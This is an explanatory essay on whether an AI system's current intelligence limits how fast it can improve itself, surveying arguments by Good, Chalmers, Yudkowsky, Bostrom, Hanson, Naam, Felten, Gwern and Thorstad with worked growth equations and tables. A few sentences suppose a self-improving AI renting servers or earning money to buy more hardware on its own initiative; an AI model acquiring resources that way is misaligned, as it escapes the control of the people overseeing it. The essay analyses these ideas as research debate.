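# Whether a System's Current Intelligence Limits How Fast It Can Become More Intelligent

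## What the claim says and the two ways to read it

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Much of the disagreement is about a feedback loop. AI systems can do part of the work of AI research, so a better system may help produce its successor sooner, and that successor may help produce the next one sooner still. Whether this loop speeds up, settles into a steady pace or gradually stops depends on what limits improvement.

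One view is that a system's current intelligence is a bottleneck to making it more intelligent. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some expect slow progress, since a system of modest ability can make only modest improvements to itself. Others see the bottleneck as a condition for very fast progress, because if research is limited mainly by a lack of intelligence, every gain in intelligence reduces that limit.

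The loop already exists in a small way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists some early cases in which researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, multiply matrices more efficiently, write code for new AI systems and run experiments that improve existing ones.

### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, rather than years or decades. This is close to the "hard" takeoff described in *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses "fast" more narrowly, for minutes to days, and "moderate" for months to years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano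 defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than machine ability. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives his definition, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented in economic history.

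An intelligence explosion is a stretch of growth in which AI improves AI and each gain comes sooner than the last, over a large range of capability. It differs from a fast takeoff, because growth can be very fast without accelerating, and an explosion can start slowly. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) includes a table of well-known views, which lists the economist Robin Hanson as expecting no intelligence explosion, but still an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. The same table lists Christiano as expecting an explosion that passes through complete economic doublings of about a year each on the way.

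### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine "good enough" to design a better one, and expected an explosion once people put it to work on that task. The better-known version dates from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected such a machine by 2000.

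This argument has a gap, because a machine that is better than humans at design may not be able to design something better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap. If humans build the first machine that is more intelligent than they are, then that machine is something humans can design. A better designer can design something more intelligent than anything humans can, so the machine can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

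Good's argument leaves open how fast the sequence of machines improves. Each machine might be 1% better than the one before and take a decade to build. The gains might also shrink, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, so that the sequence continues forever but never gets much more than 2% above where it began. Chalmers separates the argument for an intelligence explosion from the argument for a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other. Getting from Good's argument to a fast takeoff requires further premises about how hard each improvement is and whether anything besides intelligence slows the work. The bottleneck claim is an attempt to supply the second premise.

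### Where the wording comes from

The wording comes from *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of posts that began on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2021 under the byline Davidmanheim (2021). The project tried to map the hypotheses central to debates about catastrophic risk from AI and link them in software that could take probabilities as inputs. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the project's summary report.

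One block of the model collects general assumptions about intelligence, together with analogies from evolution, the brain, human culture and the history of AI. It passes four outputs to the rest of the model:

- how difficult further improvements in intelligence are at around the human level
- whether they get harder at a rapidly growing rate beyond that level, which the series takes to mean exponentially or faster
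- whether there is an upper limit to intelligence not far above the human level
- whether previous intelligence is the bottleneck to further improvement.

The second post of the series presents the fourth output in two ways. It lists the output among the potential "defeaters" of an intelligence explosion, meaning considerations that would block one. Because the output is listed next to the idea of an upper limit, readers will naturally take it to mean that a system's current intelligence holds the system back. But the post's definition contrasts intelligence with external factors, such as the need to run experiments and wait for real-world data. The post says rapid acceleration is unlikely if an external factor is the real bottleneck, so under this definition an explosion is unlikely if the claim is false.

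The fourth post, by Martin and Eth, makes this explicit by considering an explosion driven by software, in which AI that can do almost all economically relevant information processing works on improving AI. Their model predicts such an explosion if three conditions hold: improvements don't become steeply harder, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and further improvements are "bottlenecked by previous intelligence" rather than by physical processes that nobody can speed up. The second post had listed the third condition as an obstacle.

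The label most likely stands for a yes-or-no question, and "defeater" refers to the answer no. Martin and Eth's comments fit this explanation, since they call the failure of any of their three conditions a potential defeater. They also concede that this part of the model needs more internal detail, because many physical processes might set a minimum pace and people disagree a good deal about them. Still, the sentence by itself supports both readings, and each is a claim worth naming.

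### Two claims in one sentence

The *own-level claim* is that a system's present capability limits the speed or size of its next improvement, so a more intelligent version of the same system would improve faster or by more. The *scarce-input claim* is that progress in AI is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence, rather than of other research inputs such as compute, experiments, data or time.

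The word "bottleneck" invites the confusion. The bottleneck in a chain of steps sets the pace of the whole chain, so it is both what holds progress back and the only step worth widening. Someone with the own-level claim in mind focuses on how narrow the bottleneck is, while someone with the scarce-input claim in mind has noticed that a loop that produces intelligence would widen it on every pass.

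Neither claim implies the other. In 2010, Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI was software, because people still had to find the right algorithms and no one had come close. If he was right, the scarce input was human insight. Doubling the strength of the best chess program of the day would have done almost nothing to make its successor arrive sooner. The scarce-input claim would then have been true even though the own-level claim was, for practical purposes, false.

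In the reverse case, a system's current intelligence does affect how soon it improves, but only slightly. *Superintelligence 6* imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster at finding things. Staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day on searches, or 0.5% of their working time, so the change saves them 0.05%, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. If an AI research assistant took the search engine's place in this example, the own-level claim would be true of it, since its current quality would affect how soon the next version arrived. But the effect would be tiny, because search quality hardly limits the company's research.

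The guide uses the example to explain what Bostrom calls crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than the work of others. Before crossover, a system's own level may matter very little, however scarce intelligence is. Both claims can also be true, as they would be for a large group of AI researchers who have more computers than good ideas for using them. A program that gets stronger only when its owner buys a faster machine is a case where neither claim holds.

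### Putting numbers on the own-level claim

A simple equation shows how much the own-level claim leaves open:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant k represents everything else that affects that rate, such as the supply of compute. The *feedback exponent* p (Ord writes it as r) measures how strongly the rate depends on current capability. At p = 0 it doesn't depend on capability at all, so capability grows linearly. At p = 1 a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

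Intelligence has to rise twice as much in the second doubling, from 2 to 4, as in the first, from 1 to 2. At each corresponding point, the system improves 2^p times as fast as it did during the first doubling. So each doubling takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the doublings take the following times, in years.

| p | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for five (32-fold) | Total for ten (1,024-fold) |
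|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 11.2 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

At p = 1.5 the doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings takes only 3.4 years, at which point the equation gives infinite capability. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual view is that the curve may describe a large part of the rise but will stop fitting before the end. An old illustration by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff corresponds to p = 2. If machines do the work of doubling computer speed and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series is over within four years.

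The own-level claim is true in every row of the table except the top one. If a system's capability is halved, its rate of improvement falls to 71% of its previous value when p = 0.5, 50% when p = 1 and 35% when p = 1.5. The rate depends most strongly on present level at p = 1.5, where growth explodes. So nothing about takeoff follows from the own-level claim alone, and anyone who wants to argue from it to slow progress needs the further premise that p is below 1.

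The length of a takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on p. If the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, five doublings take a little over eleven months at p = 0.5, which is fast for most purposes even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

The value of p depends on how quickly ability grows relative to difficulty. In Bostrom's model, as *Superintelligence 6* summarizes it, the rate of change in intelligence equals the effort going into the problem divided by the problem's resistance to effort. Once AI does most of the work, effort grows with A. If resistance grows as the square root of A, then p is 0.5; if it stays constant, p is 1; if it falls, p is above 1. Researchers try to measure this relationship through software returns, the number of times the output of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

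The scarce-input claim enters the equation through k. Keeping k constant assumes that compute, experiments and waiting time never become the limit. Suppose p is 1.5, but no doubling can take less than six months because training runs and experiments need that long. The first three doublings take as long as before. After that, extra intelligence no longer shortens the doubling time, so growth becomes exponential instead of explosive, and ten doublings take 5.7 years instead of 3.3. Ord thinks a similar floor is likely, but he places it on the generation time, which is the time one round of the loop takes.

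The value of p also depends on how A is measured. Ord points out that chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and on the strength scale the same progress is exponential. Fitting the equation to the same programs over the same years would give a p of 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the strength scale. Even whether the own-level claim is true, when stated this way, can depend on the scale. Taking the logarithm of a measure does not change whether it reaches infinity at a finite date, but an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5 for p means little without knowing which scale was used.

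There are three main positions. Some follow Good in holding that intelligence is the scarce input, so machines that can supply it could set off an explosion. Others hold that a system's current level of intelligence keeps its progress slow, because each improvement requires more ability than the last one added. A third group, which includes the AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Kevin Kelly, places the limits outside intelligence, in the environments minds learn from and in processes that faster thinking does not speed up.

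## The view that scarce intelligence makes an explosion possible

People who expect an explosion point out that human researchers have produced all known technology with brains that hardly changed. If machines take over the research, they can also use it to improve their own intelligence. Good put this idea in a few sentences, and later writers tried to say exactly what it requires.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

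Chalmers sets the argument out with three kinds of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

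"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed even if takeoff were slow. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

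The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. It requires an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because its designers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

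The third premise asserts that the explosion will happen. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and every machine after it can build a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent again. Intelligence then grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. Most of the steps in this part of the argument are true by definition. The exception is the claim that each machine can build a successor that improves on it by as much as it improved on its creator.

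### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers derives that claim from what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the best system a designer can build is 10% more intelligent than the designer, then by the thesis that system can build something 10% more intelligent than the designer's best. Since the system is itself the designer's best, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself.

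The outcome changes completely if the thesis fails slightly at each generation. If each gain is half the previous one, a series that starts with the same 10% gain levels off about 21% above its starting point.

Chalmers calls the thesis the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. His main evidence is a comparison between people. He suggests that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from a time when the easy discoveries in computing were still available.

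The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It can be about a narrower ability than general intelligence, such as programming, provided that better programmers can build programs that are better at programming. In that case, the argument also requires programming ability to correlate with abilities that people care about, such as the ability to do science.

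In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. He called the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his series has a minimum step by definition, so its increases cannot shrink toward zero. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether any real series of machines has a minimum step, which the proportionality thesis has to establish. Chalmers accepted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, and thought the prospects for a full explosion might depend largely on this issue.

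Chalmers also repeats a parody from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Those activities include teaching teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that few people would expect. Chalmers suggests that proportionality may fail for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the brain eventually sets a limit. Good's reasoning has the same form, so it is convincing only if some fact about designing machines makes it unlike teaching.

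The proportionality thesis is a strong version of the own-level claim, since it ties the size of each improvement to the level of the system making it. The scarce-input claim is implicit in the words "absent defeaters", because Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater. He notes that most feedback loops in nature die out for lack of something such as energy. He replies briefly that he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and expects those systems to find new ways of using energy. He argues, with limited evidence, that more intelligent systems are better designers, but largely assumes that nothing else they need will run short.

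### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the same issue as an investment problem. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, run faster or find better algorithms for itself. Each of these gives it more or better thinking to use in the next round. Yudkowsky asks how large the returns on this "cognitive reinvestment" are.

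He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago the factor was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them the factor would have been below 1. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace depends on how soon each return arrives as well as how large it is.

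Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. He uses the factor to sort three views of AI:

- **Below 1, a "fizzle".** Each improvement costs far more effort than the last, so a system that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back.
- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AI gradually speeds up a world economy that was already growing, and no single system contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
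- **Well above 1 with short delays, an "explosion".** An AI rewrites its own code or rents more servers, and has the benefit long before anyone could build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky holds the third view, and a large part of his case is that short delays between investment and return allow faster growth. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if its owner keeps reinvesting the returns. One that pays out only at the end of the year would have to return more than 6,000 times the original stake to match it. He therefore expects an AI to look for software improvements first and leave slower manufacturing work until later.

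### Why a constant brain may be a poor guide

An obvious way to estimate the returns is to look at the past. Computing power has doubled at fairly regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law, and AI progress might continue at a similar pace. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law projected the same slope even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going.

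Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Engineers improve chips, so the pace of Moore's law depends on how able they are and how hard each new generation of chips is to make. If the engineers change, the pace should change too. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It's hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

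Yudkowsky thinks that a trend produced by constant brains gives a low estimate of what improving brains would do. To correct the estimate, he starts with the curve that describes progress by an unchanging mind, then lets the progress speed up the mind, which he calls "folding in". Applied to Moore's law, this gives Solomonoff's series, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Yudkowsky thinks the series points in the right direction but doesn't take it literally, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He finds further support in human evolution, where he sees no sign of steeply diminishing returns.

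He borrows from the economist Robert Lucas the principle that a pattern is a safe guide only while whatever produces it stays the same. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. For the whole history of technology, the human brain was one of the things that produced the patterns and stayed the same.

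According to Yudkowsky, Hanson answers that people forecast better when they compare a new case with similar past ones than when they reason from its inner details. Quantities such as "difficulty" and "cognitive returns" are easy to invent and hard to check. Hanson compares AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, and so expects another jump in the growth rate, after which the economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky replies that everyone who uses this method picks different past cases, as Kurzweil does with Moore's law.

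Lucas's principle is a good reason to expect the old trend to break, but we can't use it to estimate by how much. The comparison is also complicated because the number of brains at work changed, even though individual brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips, but that computing power still doubled in less time than the investment did. This matters for his argument because, when output is fed back in as effort, growth accelerates if output doubles more often than effort and slows if it doubles less often, even though the researchers keep improving. Software returns, introduced earlier, are the same comparison for AI software.

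Yudkowsky also accepts a version of the claim that a system's current intelligence limits how fast it can become more intelligent. He predicts that any self-improving system will either "bottleneck" without outside help, as he said every AI of 2013 did, or break through into a rapid explosion. A system too weak to find significant improvements stays at its current level, while one that can find them gets better at finding more. He expects few systems to improve slowly for long, since steady progress moves them toward the point where improvement becomes explosive. On this view, a long period in which AI barely improves itself is weak evidence about how fast it will improve later.

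### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's equation, which divides effort by resistance to effort, is a way of asking how quickly all this would happen. In his terms:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the amount of that weighted effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The equation relating them is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, so any prediction has to come from claims about how the two quantities change.

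Effort can come from outsiders or from the system itself. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, writes total effort as αA + β, where A is the system's intelligence, αA is its own contribution and β is everyone else's. Crossover is the point where the two contributions are equal, and after it the system's own contribution dominates. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth then becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the extra effort, and growth settles to a constant rate.

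According to Thorstad, Bostrom gives an example in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The equation produces these figures if the system starts at crossover and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. The table keeps the same starting point and initial rate of improvement, and varies only how recalcitrance changes.

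| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In every row, the system uses its intelligence to improve itself. Early progress would not help much in telling the rows apart, because the first doubling takes seven to sixteen months in all of them.

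*Superintelligence 6* summarizes Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance, which includes several ways a human-level system might improve with little effort. One missing insight might make many existing pieces work together. A system that reads quickly could absorb the contents of the internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. However, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise for some other routes to greater intelligence, such as public health and better organizations.

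A commenter in the reading group's discussion of the chapter objects that developers would probably have used cheap hardware and the text of the internet on the way to human level, so those gains may be gone by the time the system gets there. A system can also make those gains only once. A large one-time gain could carry a system some way past human level, but an explosion needs recalcitrance to stay low over the whole distance to superintelligence. Bostrom has a strong case that effort rises once AI supplies most of it, but the claim that recalcitrance stays low for long enough has much less support.

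The reading guide identifies an earlier step as the most controversial. Bostrom's argument requires human-level AI either to grow explosively before crossover or to reach crossover soon. At crossover, one project supplies more of the useful input to its own progress than the rest of the world does, which seems hard for a machine that has only just matched a human.

### Copies and speed

That objection is weaker if many copies of the machine can run at once. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program almost immediately. Hanson forecasts a rapidly growing economy because copying software emulations of human brains would let people turn computers directly into skilled labor. The first human-level system could therefore begin as thousands of researchers, each perhaps thinking faster than a person.

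Copying also creates a feedback loop that doesn't depend on any one system becoming more intelligent. If the researchers find a way to run themselves on half the computing power, the same machines can run twice as many of them.

Chalmers uses speed and numbers as a fallback in case the proportionality thesis fails. He argues that even if intelligence had a ceiling close to the human level, a machine that could complete the five-year Manhattan Project in a second would still be far above people. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team the size of the project's would have to work about 158 million times as fast. Yudkowsky estimates that thinking at least a million times as fast as ours is physically possible, partly because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and process uranium, which faster thinking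 alone doesn't do.

Extra speed is worth more than extra copies. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a thousand researchers can't finish the tenth step before anyone has finished the ninth. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast finishes every step sooner, as long as the steps consist of thought. Yudkowsky ranks the number of minds below their size and speed, and all three below the quality of their algorithms. He thinks Hanson's forecast is too low because it counts only the extra workers. Hanson replied that leaving something out of his model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible.

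Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that the first advanced AI will need a large share of the world's computing power just to run slowly. Little hardware would then be left for copies, and the only quick way to speed the system up would be to improve its algorithms. He can't rule this out, but notes that a system with inefficient algorithms and a great deal of hardware would also have the most to gain from better algorithms.

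Copies and speed make a better case for a fast takeoff than for an explosion. Suppose the feedback exponent is 0.5, so each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 75 years. Suppose also that copying provides a thousand times as much research effort from the start, and progress speeds up in proportion. The same ten doublings then take 27 days, although each still takes longer than the one before. If many steps have to wait for earlier ones or for experiments, and the extra effort therefore makes the work only ten times as fast, the ten doublings take seven and a half years. The result depends heavily on how much of AI research is limited by a shortage of thinking.

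## The view that a system's own level keeps its progress slow

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same feedback loop. If a system's pace of improvement depends on its ability, then a system of ordinary ability should improve at an ordinary pace. As numbered premises, the argument against a fast takeoff runs:

1. How fast a system can improve itself depends on its present capability.
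2. The first system to take over AI research is no better at it than the people who built it.
3. The system has to pass through every level in between and can't skip any of them.
4. Each level is harder to reach than the one before.

The first two premises imply that progress doesn't suddenly speed up when AI takes over the research. The other two are supposed to rule out runaway progress later, because each gain in ability is used up in achieving a harder next step. The first premise is the own-level claim. The fourth, called the Hard Intelligence Hypothesis, is that each gain in intelligence requires more capability than the last.

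### No jump at the handover

*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post from about 2012, puts numbers on the first half of the argument. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.) It considers a system that is as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers combined. That system would make progress at the same rate they do, which hasn't been very fast.

Suppose this system arrives in 2080, after 80 years of AI research. If the quality of its software is measured in years of work by the whole research community, the system starts at 80. In its first year it does one more year's worth of research, a gain of 1/80, or about 1.3%. If quality then compounds, the author calculates that it takes about 58 years to double (a rate of exactly 1/80 would make it about 55). This growth is exponential, with a feedback exponent of 1, but it is much too slow to be a fast takeoff.

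The reasoning about pace is sound, but the 58-year figure comes from the choice of unit. If the researchers of 2080 were doubling the efficiency of AI software every year, a system that matched all of them would also double it in a year. The figure also assumes fixed hardware. In the author's model, four times the hardware makes the system four times as intelligent, which would cut the doubling time to about 14 years. The system might then earn money to buy more hardware, though the author thinks careful planning could stop a system that isn't yet superintelligent from getting it.

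In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay first published in 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam gives a reason to expect even less at the handover. He argues that the first AI to surpass a human won't surpass the whole group of people who helped produce it. He puts that group at tens or hundreds of thousands, including the people who developed the AI's chips and the machines that make them. He expects the new AI to get some good job offers but not to take over the world.

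However, if a system that matches one researcher can run as thousands of fast copies, research could speed up a great deal at the handover even though no copy is better than the people who built it. The second premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about ability than about total output.

Even if the premise is true of output as well, it only describes the start. The machines in Solomonoff's series of ever faster computers begin at exactly the human pace and don't skip any steps. Their speed still grows without limit within four years, because the steps don't get harder.

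If a system can't skip steps, it can't take off in the way Bostrom suggests might be possible, with a single clever insight into software producing superintelligence. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. If Thorstad is right, a fast takeoff has to consist of many quick steps, and the speed of each step depends on how hard it is.

### How much harder each step has to be

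Harder steps don't necessarily slow progress, because the system also becomes more capable with each one. *Why AI may not foom* compares the two effects by ranking all the possible improvements to an AI's software, starting with those that give the most benefit for the least work. It then divides the list into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. The system works twice as fast at the start of each new tier as it did at the start of the last, so a tier that is twice as hard as the one before takes the same time.

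The table applies this test to the equation from the first section, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| Each doubling is harder than the last by a factor of | Feedback exponent p | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1 | the same time | 10 years |
| 2.83 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 4 | 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years |

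Improvement gets harder in every row, including the first, where growth explodes, so the four premises can all be true even if an intelligence explosion happens. To rule out an explosion, the Hard Intelligence Hypothesis must include the premise that difficulty rises faster than ability, so that each doubling is more than twice as hard as the last. *The AI explosion might never happen*, another LessWrong post, quotes the term "software fizzle" for this case, in which the doublings get slower and slower.

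*Why AI may not foom* leaves open which row describes AI, but offers some evidence from compilers, the programs that turn human-written code into instructions for a machine. Compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made a typical program that works with whole numbers run 3.3 times as fast, and a typical one that works with decimals 8.1 times as fast. Those speeds doubled every 18 and 10 years respectively, far slower than chips improved over the same period. This shows that some software problems are hard, but the two overall speedups can't show whether those problems got harder over time.

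A more pessimistic model comes from Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, who published it in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Felten starts from computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in a straight line. He then asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a designer's intelligence brought only linear gains in its performance as a designer. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

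dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T log T, only slightly faster than linearly. Going from 1,000 units of intelligence to 1,000,000 would only double the rate of improvement, whereas with a feedback exponent of 1 it would multiply the rate by a thousand. If the first doubling from 1,000 units takes a year, ten doublings take about 584 years, which is between the last two rows of the table.

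The own-level claim is true in Felten's model, because a more intelligent machine always improves faster, but the advantage is too small to matter. Felten finds this kind of diminishing return "very plausible" for machine design but says we can't know for sure. He concludes only that Good was not justified in saying an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people who predict one have to explain why machine design is unlike chess.

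### The argument from computational complexity

Felten describes the issue as a question in computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Sorting a list twice as long takes only a little more than twice the work. For some other problems, doubling the size quadruples the work, and for others the work grows exponentially with size.

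Naam suggests that designing minds may be like modeling molecules, which is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Exact solutions are out of reach for systems with more than a few electrons, and even with the fastest approximations, the work grows with the square of the system's size. If the difficulty of designing minds grows the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, with the total leveling off at double the first AI's intelligence.

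Naam's figures follow if every designer has the same amount of time, works in proportion to its intelligence and builds each new mind from scratch. If the human team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the AI does twice as much work as the team did. Because the work needed to build a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence, twice the work produces a mind 1.41 times as intelligent as the AI, at 2.83. That mind does 1.41 times as much work as the AI did, which brings the next one to 3.36. The series approaches 4 without reaching it.

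The ceiling depends on the assumption that researchers start from nothing each time. They usually keep what they have and do only the additional work. If it takes 4 units of work to reach an intelligence of 2 and 8 units to reach 2.83, then a system already at 2 needs only 4 more. The same quadratic difficulty then gives steady linear growth with no ceiling, as in the last row of the table. This growth is still slow, so Naam still has reason to doubt a fast takeoff. But quadratic difficulty doesn't imply that improvement would stop altogether.

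In the 2014 version of Naam's example, the AI could design only a successor that was 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that this can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent. The updated essay uses the 40% figure instead. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, offered an early and friendly rebuttal, comparing the question to estimates of how many alien civilizations exist, which multiply several probabilities that nobody knows well.

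Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also criticizes the use of complexity theory itself. The theory's most discouraging results are about finding the perfect answer in the worst case. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and found a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the best possible. An AI designer needs only a better design, not the best one. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so one agent can be a thousand times faster than another even if the time they need grows equally steeply with the size of the problem.

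Gwern also replies that a small lead can matter. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, and in 2016 the top chess program was rated 476 points above his peak rating. By the Elo formula, it would take about 94% of the points in single games against him and win 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also add up for investors and shipping companies. Humans transformed the planet even though brains show diminishing returns to size, since a human has 113 times as many neurons as a cat but doesn't seem 113 times as intelligent.

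These are good reasons to think that an AI facing steep difficulty could still become very powerful, but weaker reasons to expect it to improve quickly. Gwern argues that Naam's curve levels off only because Naam holds computing resources fixed, and that the AI could keep doubling its intelligence by using more computation for each doubling. But someone would have to provide the extra computers, and the speed of the takeoff would depend on how soon they arrived. Gwern's reply shows that progress need not level off, but it doesn't show that each doubling would take less time than the last.

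### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Thorstad makes the most detailed case that difficulty does rise. His paper gives five reasons to doubt a sustained explosion:

- It is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the quantities, such as processing speed, that have grown so quickly in recent decades.

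The first is about the burden of proof. Thorstad recalls a well-known model of world population from 1960, which fitted the accelerating growth of the time and implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that we can't infer how long a rise will last from a curve that fits its early part.

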